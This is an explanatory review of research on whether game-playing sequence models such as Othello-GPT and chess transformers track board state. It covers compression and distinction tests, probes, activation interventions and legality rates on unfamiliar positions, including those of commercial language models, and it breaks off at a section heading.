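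A longer continuation can distinguish the two games. If Black plays F3, White can reply B5 in the first game, trapping the black discs on C5 and D5 against the white one on E5. In the second game C5 is empty, so B5 is illegal. Other continuations take more moves to distinguish the games. If Black plays F5 instead, White has the same four replies in both games (C4, C6, G4 and G6). If White then plays C4, Black has five legal moves in the first game and seven in the second.

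### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues base two tests on such continuations. For two positions $p$ and $q$, the boundary $B(p,q)$ is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $p$ but not from $q$. Every move in such a continuation except the last is legal from both positions. For example, if $p$ is the position after C5, E6 and $q$ is the position after D6, E6, then $B(p,q)$ contains the continuation F3, B5. A model's boundary, $B_m(s,t)$, is the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after prefix $s$ but not after prefix $t$.

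The distinction test takes two different positions and a prefix leading to each. It gives two scores:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B(p,q)\cap(L_m(s)\setminus L_m(t))|}{|B(p,q)|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m(s,t)\cap(L(p)\setminus L(q))|}{|B_m(s,t)|}$$

Some continuations are legal after $s$ but illegal after $t$. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after $s$ and rejects after $t$. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after $s$ and rejects after $t$ that really are legal after $s$ and illegal after $t$. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every prefix.

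The compression test takes two move orders that lead to the same position. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The model scores 1 for the pair if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, the move orders C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave White with only two legal moves, C4 and E6. Suppose a model represents the board correctly after the second order, but after the first it misses the last change of colour on D5 and treats that disc as white. B5, D3, D7 and F5 would then also look legal for White. The model's most probable move might still be C4, in which case it would pass a top-1 legality test after both orders. It would fail the compression test, because it accepts B5 after the first order and rejects it after the second.

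There are too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first prefix and check whether the model also accepts each of those moves after the second prefix. A move counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a single rejected move fails the pair. From a position at ply 3, this makes about 1,700 checks per pair. If rejections were independent, a model that passed 98% of pairs would reject a move in only about one check in 85,000.

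For Othello, the pairs come from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games pass through. This limits the test to early positions. A thousand games form about 500,000 pairs of games, and with the position counts given earlier, only about a dozen of those pairs should share a board at ply 7 and fewer than one at ply 9. The ordinary Othello-GPT had seen almost all such short prefixes in training, but the sampled continuations soon diverge from the training games, so most of the individual checks come after prefixes that are new to the model.

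### The scores for Othello-GPT

Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on the two models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Othello-GPT trained on random synthetic games almost passes the stricter tests. According to the abstract, in every domain studied the models' picture of the world is "far less coherent" than it appears, but according to the appendix, this model did recover the true one. The stricter tests therefore strengthen the case that it tracks the board state. They make exact recall even less plausible and count against any heuristic that depends on the order of the first few moves.

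The model trained on championship games does badly on all three scores. Vafa and colleagues add that the two models performed similarly on earlier measures, which is hard to reconcile with the top-1 error rates of 0.01% and 5.17% that Li and colleagues reported.

Neither of these models is the one trained without C5. For that model, the pair C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 would be especially informative, because the first sequence never begins a game in its training data and the second begins about 550,000. If the model passed the compression test on many such pairs, it would be treating the missing opening like familiar ones that lead to the same board. This test would be much more sensitive than looking for a difference in the second decimal place of an average error rate.

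### Forcing a model off its usual path

Vafa and colleagues also had each model play out games and replaced some of its moves. A "random detour" substitutes a random legal move, and an "adversarial detour" substitutes the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of games in which the model never made an illegal move.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
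|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship model, random detours | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship model, adversarial detours | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Synthetic model, random detours | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Synthetic model, adversarial detours | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

If the model always plays its most probable move, as in the similar test on street directions, the first column means little, because the model would repeat the same game every time it began from the same start. The second column is more informative. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games contain no detour. The championship model stayed legal in 66% of games, so only about a quarter of the games that did contain a detour can have stayed legal.

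Vafa and colleagues say that the championship model "fails immediately" under detours. Its ordinary error rate, compounded over a whole game, would produce part of this failure. When detours replace 10% of moves, the model chooses about 54 moves itself. At an error rate of 5.17% per move, about 6% of games would stay legal, and 5% did. When detours are more frequent, the model does worse than this error rate predicts. With half the moves replaced, the same rate would leave about 20% of games legal, but only 1% were, which implies an error rate of around 14% for each move the model chose. Detours therefore do make the model less accurate, but by much less than the share of completely legal games suggests.

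### How the probability threshold affects the scores

The definitions of compression and distinction refer to moves with a probability above zero, but a trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability. The tests therefore need a threshold below which a move counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues varied this threshold for models they trained on routes through Manhattan. The figures below are for the model trained on random walks. Its most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time.

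| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, the model accepts almost any turn, so it treats two routes to the same place alike but cannot tell different places apart. At a high threshold, small differences in probability make it accept a turn after one route and reject it after the other. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, since none gives perfect scores on both tests. That is true, but the same model can score 0.79 and 0.97 or 0.46 and 1.00 depending on the threshold, and the first pair indicates a much less serious failure.

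They report no such comparison for Othello. A 1% threshold works well for the synthetic model, because the ideal probability of each of $K$ legal moves is $1/K$, which falls below 1% only when $K$ exceeds 100. The threshold is a poor fit for the championship model, because the model fails a pair if it gives an unpopular legal move a probability of 1.1% after one move order and 0.9% after the other. A test with well over a thousand checks per pair is very likely to include such a move.

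The difference in probability might be correct, because people who choose one move order may play differently afterwards from people who choose the other, and a good predictor of human games should reflect that. A model could therefore track the board perfectly, predict human moves well and still get a compression score of zero. The championship model's illegal moves are better evidence that it doesn't track the board than its compression score is.

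### The 2025 follow-up

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model trained to predict next moves learns a new task from a few examples. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small set of labelled games, and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards.

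The transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board. In four recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one move to the next, training raised the first score but lowered the second.

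The random-label test is weaker evidence against Othello-GPT than it seems. Vafa and colleagues report that their models' top moves in Othello were legal about 90% of the time, but elsewhere describe the rate as nearly 100%. If the first figure is right, their models' error rate is about a thousand times Othello-GPT's. A model that tracks the board may also retain the order of the moves, and a small set of random labels gives it little reason to favour either kind of information. The test measures what a model tends to rely on when it learns a new task, rather than what it uses to choose moves.

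Vafa and colleagues also trained a next-move model further to output the whole board, and found that even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. In the labelling experiment, the models' predictions were more similar for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. The positions after C5, E6 and after D6, E6, for example, are different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models recover "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves.

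A transformer could merge two such positions without harming its later predictions, because it has access to the whole list of moves at every ply. It can ignore the difference between C5 and D6 while both games allow the same replies, and still use that difference two plies later. A player who remembered only the merged position could not recover the difference. Othello-GPT may therefore track each part of the board only when that part affects which moves are legal, and still pass tests of longer continuations.

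### Reading the board from the model's activations

All these tests compare a model's outputs with the rules. Researchers can also look for a representation of the board in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations after a given prefix whether each square is empty, black or white.

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on Othello-GPT. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the seventh of the model's eight layers. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, and always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. For the model trained on championship games, the nonlinear probe's best error rate was 9.4%.

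The comparison with the untrained network matters because a powerful probe might work out the board from the moves by itself. An untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, but the probe could recover little of the board from it. Training on next moves must therefore have produced much of the board information that the probe finds in the trained network. Legal play alone would not show this, since a model could in principle choose legal moves without representing the colours of most discs.

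An error rate of 1.7% per square still means about one wrong square per board. That is far more than expected for a model that predicts an illegal move only once in 10,000 times, unless the wrong squares rarely affect the chosen move or the model represents the right colour in a form the probe cannot read.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simpler form, with each disc encoded as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent instead of as black or white. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" each time the turn passes. A linear probe trained to detect "black" has to fit a pattern that reverses at every ply, whereas one trained to detect "mine" can fit a constant pattern and is almost always right. Because a linear probe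 can do little computation itself, its success is stronger evidence that the model has already computed the board state.

But a probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a one-layer Othello model encodes the board linearly, though only deeper models use that information to make predictions. Similarly, probes could read the current intersection from the Manhattan models in 91% to 99% of cases, but the models' compression scores were between 0.05 and 0.50.

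### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board by changing that representation. They gave the model a partial game, picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for instance from white to black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise information about the original board reappears. Then they checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board.

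If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it counts twice. They did this in 1,000 cases where legal play could reach the altered board and 1,000 where it could not.

| Altered board | Errors without the change | Errors with the change |
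|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Changing the model's representation of one square was enough to change its predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. After the change, the model made about one wrong choice in every 17 cases on reachable boards and one in every 33 on unreachable ones.

The unreachable boards provide evidence that withheld openings cannot provide, because a test made of move lists can only produce reachable positions. No game in any training set leads to an unreachable board, so the model cannot have stored the position or a prefix for it. Its success on these boards counts against even the looser kinds of recall that the C5 test does not rule out. The boards were not completely unfamiliar, though, because each differed by only one square from a board the model had computed from a real partial game.

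Li and colleagues used the same technique to measure how much each square contributes to the model's top choice. For the synthetic model, the squares that make the move legal mattered most. For the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

Later work made the changes simpler and more precise. Nanda and colleagues altered the model's moves by shifting its activations along the direction found by their linear probe. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports nearly perfect results with such linear changes, after which the model predicted only moves that were legal on the altered board. These experiments strongly support the view that Othello-GPT first computes a representation of the board and then uses it to predict a move.

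### Local rules and the rules of the game

None of this shows how the model works out the board. The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* attributes this step to local heuristics, partly because the model often strengthens and then weakens its representation of a square from layer to layer. One would expect this if several fallible rules contributed to the answer. The post is an interim report and does not rule out that the model has also learned a single compact procedure.

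Singh and colleagues tested for such rules more systematically. They fitted decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of individual neurons. Many neurons closely followed compact rules, and when they intervened on these neurons, the model's behaviour changed as the rules predicted. They also found computation that was spread over many neurons and did not reduce to such rules.

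Shortcuts may be equivalent to the rules of Othello for the second half of the model's task, which is finding the legal moves once the board is known. On an 8×8 board, exactly 960 patterns of discs in a line make a move legal on one of the 60 squares that players can fill. One pattern that makes A1 legal, for example, is an opposing disc on B1 and the player's own disc on C1. A model that checked all 960 patterns would be applying the complete rule for legal moves, even though each check is local. A standard transformer of Othello-GPT's width has 2,048 neurons in each layer, so it has room for all 960 checks.

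The colours, however, can't be worked out exactly from a short list of local patterns in the moves, because a disc can change colour many times and each change depends on the colours of other discs at that moment. Shortcuts are most likely to replace step-by-step tracking here, and they could fail. The rule described earlier, which marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's after a player takes A4, is one such shortcut.

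The interventions can't help settle this question, because they replace the colours the model has worked out with ones the researchers chose, and so test only how the model uses a board once it has one. The compression test does examine how the model works out the colours, and the synthetic model's 0.98 means that any shortcuts it uses must give nearly the same answers after different early move orders. But the pairs of games in that test differ only in the first few moves. A harder test would compare long games that reach the same late position by very different routes, or select positions in which a known shortcut gives the wrong colour.

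### Scoring the position directly

*Chess-World-Model*, the benchmark by Walker and Lyons, scores a model's board position directly instead of inferring it from the model's moves, and requires all 75 labels to be correct. This catches mistakes that a legality test would miss, such as an error about castling rights in a position where the model would not have castled.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), all trained on human games. The random test games averaged 328 plies and the human ones 69, so they added a third test that cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the share of positions that the largest models, with 35 to 43 million weights, got completely right.

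| Model | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

On human games, the models perform almost equally well. On random games of the same length, the transformer's error rate rises about 65-fold, from 0.04% to 2.62%. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training games, so new symbols cannot explain the increase. As in the C5 test, only the combinations of moves are new, but here they remain new throughout the game.

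Errors also accumulate within a game. The transformer tracked 99.6% of the human games correctly from start to finish, but only 77% of the random games of the same lengths. In the full-length random games, its accuracy fell from 99.99% in the first 20 plies to 90% between plies 80 and 100, and to zero by ply 500.

The strict scoring exaggerates some of these failures. In the full-length games, Gated DeltaNet got the whole board right 87% of the time, but both move counters right only 66% of the time. Its 61% therefore reflects errors in counting through very long games more than errors in following the pieces, and the counters don't affect which moves are legal. The transformer had more trouble with the board itself, getting all 64 squares right only 81% of the time.

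Walker and Lyons gave their models the correct position after every ply during training, so these results do not apply directly to models like Othello-GPT. A next-move predictor has to work out any board it needs from the moves alone. The benchmark shows that a transformer of this size can score almost perfectly on familiar kinds of games and still lose track of the board in unfamiliar ones, even when it has the correct positions to learn from.

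## Chess models tested on positions unlike their training games

In the withheld-opening test, only the first move of each game is unfamiliar. Researchers have tested chess models on positions much further from their training games. Some of these models take a list of moves as input, as Othello-GPT does, and others take the position as a FEN string. The table orders the tests roughly by how far they are from the training games.

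| Test positions | What is unfamiliar | What the models read |
|---|---|---|
| New human games | The sequence of moves | Moves |
| Games that begin with random legal moves | The opening and the positions it leads to | Moves |
| Positions with, for example, three white queens | A combination of pieces left out of training | FEN |
| Chess variants with other starting arrangements | Where the pieces stand, and sometimes the aim of the game | FEN |
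| Boards crowded with knights | Almost everything except how each piece moves | FEN |

A model can keep to the rules on such boards and still play badly, so legality and playing strength need separate scores.

### Playing strength after random beginnings

Karvonen trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million weights, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read the games one character at a time in the notation used in chess books, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which gives the piece and its destination square but usually not its starting square. During games, 99.8% of the larger network's moves and 99.6% of the smaller network's were legal. Karvonen reports in his first post on the project that a 50-million-weight network trained on games by the chess engine Stockfish reached 99.7%.

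He then had both models play 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. The scores count a draw as half a win.

| Model | Normal start | After 20 random moves | After 20 random moves, with added "skill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights | 69.6% | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 million weights | 49.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |

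*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's second post, offers an explanation for the fall other than a failure to generalise. The model's task is to predict the players' next moves, not to win. Players who begin with 20 random moves are probably weak, so a good predictor should continue with weak but legal moves.

To test this, Karvonen used a probe that reads from the model's activations whether White is a weak player (rated below 1550) or a strong one (above 2050). It classified 90.5% of players correctly in ordinary games, and it classified White as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random beginnings. He also averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations while the model played (the added "skill" in the table). This raised the larger model's score from the normal start only from 69.6% to 72.3%,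 but after random beginnings it restored half of the score the model had lost.

The result of the adjustment is better evidence than the probe result. Karvonen trained the probe on the middle of ordinary games, and it had only two possible answers. The adjustment may also have recovered more than half of the lost performance. Random moves leave some boards lopsided, which should pull any player's score towards 50%. If the larger model should be expected to score 50% on these boards, the adjustment recovered about 80% of the lost performance. Karvonen says he can't tell whether the remaining gap comes from poor generalisation or from the crudeness of the adjustment.

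He gives no separate legal-move rate for random openings, saying only that he kept the adjustments small enough for more than 98% of moves to stay legal. His scores therefore show a large loss of strength but are little evidence of whether the model still followed the rules.

### Legality after random beginnings

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained a network with 86 million weights on the same Lichess games, written in UCI. On 10,000 unseen games, 99.85% of its moves were legal. They then had it play Black from 1,000 different beginnings and counted the games in which it at least once made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

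White's moves came from several sources. One program played random legal moves. Another played the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability. An "attacker" looked one step ahead and chose the legal move that would make the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

| How White chose moves | 10 plies from a training game | 20 random plies | 40 random plies | 60 random plies |
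|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| By the model's own preference | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | About 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model has not captured the abstract rules of chess. The attacker's results do show that the model has many weaknesses. But the middle row, where only the beginning is unfamiliar, is closest to Karvonen's test. In that row, the model failed less often after 20 or 40 random plies than after a familiar beginning.

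The definition of failure probably explains this. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown of failures from familiar beginnings, when White followed the model's preferences, the model made an illegal move in only 3.0% of games but wrongly predicted the end in 21.2%. The paper doesn't account for the rest of the 28.7% total. About 70% of the Lichess training games stop before the rules would end them, mostly because someone resigns after a blunder, so a model that predicts an early end may be imitating its training games well.

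Failures after random beginnings aren't broken down this way, so it is unclear how much of the 49.5% comes from illegal moves. After familiar beginnings, games against a random White lasted about 50 further plies, or 25 moves by the model. If games after 60 random plies were equally long and every failure was an illegal move, the model's error rate would be about 2.7% per move, 18 times its rate on human games.

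Some of the increase may also come from starting later in the game, since the familiar beginnings were 10 plies long and the random ones at least 20. Testing the model on 60-ply beginnings from human games would separate this effect from that of unfamiliar positions.

Unfamiliar game length can cause failures by itself. Balogh and Jelasity trained another version of the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. On unseen games 99.98% of its moves were legal, but it failed in 91% of games against a White player that moved at random. Many such models became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 plies, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't rely on a representation of the board that is independent of length. There may be a simpler cause. A network of this design learns a separate code for each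 place in the move sequence, and the codes for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. A model could therefore track the board perfectly for 150 plies and then be unable to process its input.

### Removing positions with extra pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) withheld certain kinds of position from training, rather than openings. They started with about 528 million positions from human games, each labelled with Stockfish's choice of best move. They removed about 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both situations can arise in a normal game, but only after a pawn has promoted. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on the remaining positions.

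The filter seems to leave promotion in the data. A board has the usual number of pieces when a pawn is about to become a queen, and also when a new queen has replaced a captured queen. The model could therefore learn how pawns promote and how queens move, but its training data included no positions in which a player has extra queens.

The model's input is a FEN string, which specifies what is on every square, so the model does not need to reconstruct the board from moves. It also imitates an engine's choice instead of continuing a transcript. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can apply the rules to an unfamiliar board, but it cannot show whether a model like Othello-GPT would track such a board correctly. The network chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

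The table shows how often the model's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice. Each set has 1,000 boards, except the Chess960 set, which has 959 starting positions.

| Test set | Boards with fewer than three legal moves | Legal | Matches Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 3.5% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 1.0% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 1.9% | 99.6% | 67.7% |
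| Game positions with extra pieces | 18.1% | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 22.6% | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starts | 0% | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starts | 0% | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Knights and rooks | 0% | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model made no mistakes on two thousand ordinary boards, so its true error rate there is probably below 0.15%, though not necessarily zero. In full games of standard chess, 99.92% of its moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may come from promotions, which made 0.29% of the boards in those games unfamiliar. But if the model made mistakes on 2.8% of the unfamiliar boards, as it did on the test set with extra pieces, they would account for less than 0.01 percentage points of the 0.08% error rate. Most of the mistakes must therefore have come on boards of a familiar kind.

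The drop from 100% to about 97% on the removed kinds of position may also be partly due to the positions themselves, not just their absence from training. A player facing several queens often has very few legal moves, which makes an illegal move much easier to make. Nearly a fifth of the boards with extra pieces allow only one or two legal moves, compared with one in 28 ordinary positions. In the puzzles of the removed kinds, which have about as many legal moves as ordinary positions, 99.6% of the model's moves were legal. A second model trained on all 528 million positions would show how much of the drop is due to the filter, but Mészáros and colleagues don't report one.

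Recall of positions does not easily explain a 97% rate of legal moves. The rate is consistent with a model that has learned how a queen moves and can apply this to each queen separately, which is roughly what Mészáros and colleagues mean by compositional generalisation. A set of local heuristics could produce the same result if each one dealt with a single piece and its surroundings.

### Pinned pieces

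All four illegal moves on the removed kinds of puzzle were attempts to move a pinned piece. A piece is pinned when it stands between its own king and an enemy queen, rook or bishop, so that moving it off the line would expose the king to capture. In one of these puzzles, Black's queen could give checkmate by moving from d5 to g2, but it is shielding Black's king from White's queen on b3.

The model did not overlook pins in general. There was a pinned piece on 342 of the boards, and the model moved one illegally on only four, or 1.2%. (It could also avoid the mistake by choosing another piece.)

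A pin is hard to detect with a rule that covers one piece at a time. The queen's path from d5 to g2 is clear, and the move is illegal only because of two other pieces on a different line. The chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on transcripts also often left its own king in check, even after it had almost stopped moving pieces in ways they can't move. That model had to reconstruct the board first, so its mistakes could have come from getting the board wrong. The FEN model was given the correct board, so at least some errors of this kind are failures to apply a rule. Pleiss and colleagues report a related weakness in general-purpose language models. On randomly arranged boards, most of these models' illegal moves came when they were in check.

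The checkmate example also shows how training on good moves can make a model more likely to play illegal ones. The model learned to choose the move an engine would choose, and a queen move that gives checkmate is usually the best move on the board.

### Other starting arrangements

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. It has 960 starting positions, including the normal one. Play from the normal start can reach only three of the others, because only knights and rooks can move while all the pawns are on their starting squares. The remaining 956 cannot occur in a normal game, although they look much more like the training data than a reachable position with three queens does.

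A model could score 100% for legality by ignoring the back row and always opening with d2d4, so the score of 96.45% is less impressive than it looks. No starting position puts a king in check, so moving any pawn one or two squares forward is always legal.

Mészáros and colleagues list 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves by the model. These total 925, exactly the number of legal moves implied by its score. The other 34 moves were illegal, so they were almost certainly attempts to move a piece from the back row. If so, about 31% of the model's 108 attempts to move a piece other than a pawn were illegal. The paper doesn't list the illegal moves, but one plausible reason is that the model sometimes played a familiar knight move from a square the knight had already left.

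The model's pawn moves also suggest habit. It opened with d2d4 or c2c4 on 72% of the boards, compared with 28% for Stockfish. Its move was among Stockfish's ten best 88.8% of the time, but a random choice among the serious first moves would be there 83% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues note that there are only about twelve such moves, since neither player usually moves a pawn just one square. The model beat chance more clearly on a stricter test, matching Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a random choice.

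Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games against five weakened levels of Stockfish, in standard chess, Chess960 and a variant called Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. For Horde they used a version of Stockfish that supports variants.

| Game | Legal moves | Score against the engines | Games with an illegal move, if the model makes 40 moves |
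|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.92% | 61% | 3% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 23% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 81% |

The last column assumes that mistakes are independent. In the Chess960 games, Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the games tested the model on middlegames reached from unusual starting positions, not on the starting positions themselves.

In Chess960 the model's playing strength fell much more than its ability to make legal moves. Its Lichess ratings seem to contradict this, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and lose as much strength as the model does without them, whereas Stockfish calculates its moves in the same way in both games. But the engine matches are the fairer comparison, because the model's Lichess opponents were very different in the two games. Their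 average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and the share of games played against humans was 14% and 57% respectively.

Horde changes the aim of the game as well as the board. The model made legal moves 94.7% of the time as White, with only pawns to move, and 97.2% of the time as Black, with an ordinary set of pieces. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Capturing undefended pieces helps Black in Horde, as it does in ordinary chess, so the wins as Black don't show that the model understood the new aim.

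### Boards full of knights

The most extreme boards have both kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights, with White to move. A player starts with two knights and eight pawns, so White can't have more than ten knights in a normal game. Some of the less crowded boards could in principle arise if White promoted enough pawns to knights.

The model made a legal move on 90.2% of these boards. Black has only a king, which can't give check or pin anything, so White doesn't have to deal with checks or pins. The other 9.8% must be more basic mistakes, such as moving a knight to a square that another white piece already occupies. White has 13 pieces on an average board, if the numbers of rooks and knights are evenly spread. A model that moved a knight correctly but ignored what stood on the target square would be right about 80% of the time. The score of 90.2% is about halfway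 between that and perfect play.

The model's strategic skill, by contrast, disappeared. Its move was Stockfish's first choice on 2.0% of the boards and among Stockfish's ten best on 13.8%. White has an estimated 70 or so legal moves in such a position, so choosing among them at random would do about as well.

Matching Stockfish's move is a poor measure of quality here, however, because White is so far ahead that dozens of moves may be equally good. Ruoss and colleagues, who made the training labels, gave every move that leads to a forced checkmate the same value of 100%, no matter how long the checkmate takes, and broke ties arbitrarily. The model therefore had little chance to learn which winning move Stockfish would choose. This may also explain some of the fall to 30% on boards with extra pieces, which are often just as one-sided. Checking whether the model's move keeps the win would be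 more informative than checking whether it matches Stockfish's.

### Equivalent tests for transcript models

A model that reads only moves can't be tested on most of these boards. A transcript lists moves from the normal starting position, and no legal sequence of moves leads from there to fifteen knights. Legal play can produce a third queen, and a researcher could remove every game where this happens from a set of transcripts, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

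Karvonen came closer by changing his model's internal representation of the board, much as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. In each of 5,000 positions, he found the piece that the model was about to move and subtracted from the activations the pattern that a probe associated with that piece on that square. He left the transcript unchanged, sampled five moves from the model, and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece.

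The change raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without it, the illegal moves usually involved the removed piece. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and kept one that worked, the figure rose to about 98%, but this is an upper limit because he chose the strength by checking whether the moves were legal.

The model was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves, even when the board no longer matched the transcript. Some of the remaining 8% may be caused by the method, which also made the model's representation of other pieces less distinct. Each altered board differs from a real one by a single piece, so it is much closer to the training data than a board full of knights.

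## Language models whose training data is unknown

Researchers can't withhold an opening from a commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because only its developer controls the training data.

General-purpose models are also trained on chess in many forms besides lists of moves. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) built a chess training set partly by extracting chess text from C4, the Pile and other public collections of web text. The set also includes 17.5 million online games, about 8,000 chess books, 140,000 forum posts and the transcripts of some 83,000 videos. A commercial model may have been trained on any of this. Even if its developer deleted every game that begins d2d4, the books and forum posts would still discuss the positions that follow.

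Researchers therefore estimate how familiar a position is likely to be to a model. Pleiss and colleagues do this with the database of master games mentioned earlier, then check whether models break the rules more often in less familiar positions.

### Three groups of positions

Pleiss and colleagues tested each model on 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three groups.

- **Common positions** appear in at least 1,000 master games. The search for them worked outwards from the starting position and stopped at 500, so they all come from the first few moves.
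- **20-ply positions** follow ten random legal moves by each side and don't appear in the database.
- **Random boards** have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. No side has more pieces of a kind than at the start of a game, and the player who is not about to move can't be in check.

The ten-piece limit comes from the games the researchers generated with a chess engine. Positions missing from the database had about 20 pieces on average.

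Each model received the position as a FEN string and had to name the best move without tools. It gave the move twice, in UCI and in the notation used in chess books, with a justification of at most three sentences. The table shows the share of illegal moves. The GPT rows use the UCI answers, while the Gemini and Claude rows use the book notation because the paper breaks down their results only for that notation.

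| Model and reasoning setting | Common | 20-ply | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (no setting) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (no setting) | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The newest of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. Pleiss and colleagues collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026.

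For every model that made mistakes on familiar positions, the error rate rose with each step away from them. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns tied to familiar arrangements of pieces and have not learned rules they can apply to any position.

The researchers also measured move quality, using Stockfish to estimate how much each move worsened the player's position. On random boards, the legal moves made by GPT models without extra reasoning were no better than randomly chosen legal moves. The researchers treat this as weaker evidence, because good moves may be harder to find on such boards. They rely mainly on legality, since the rules are the same in every position.

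### The effect of more reasoning

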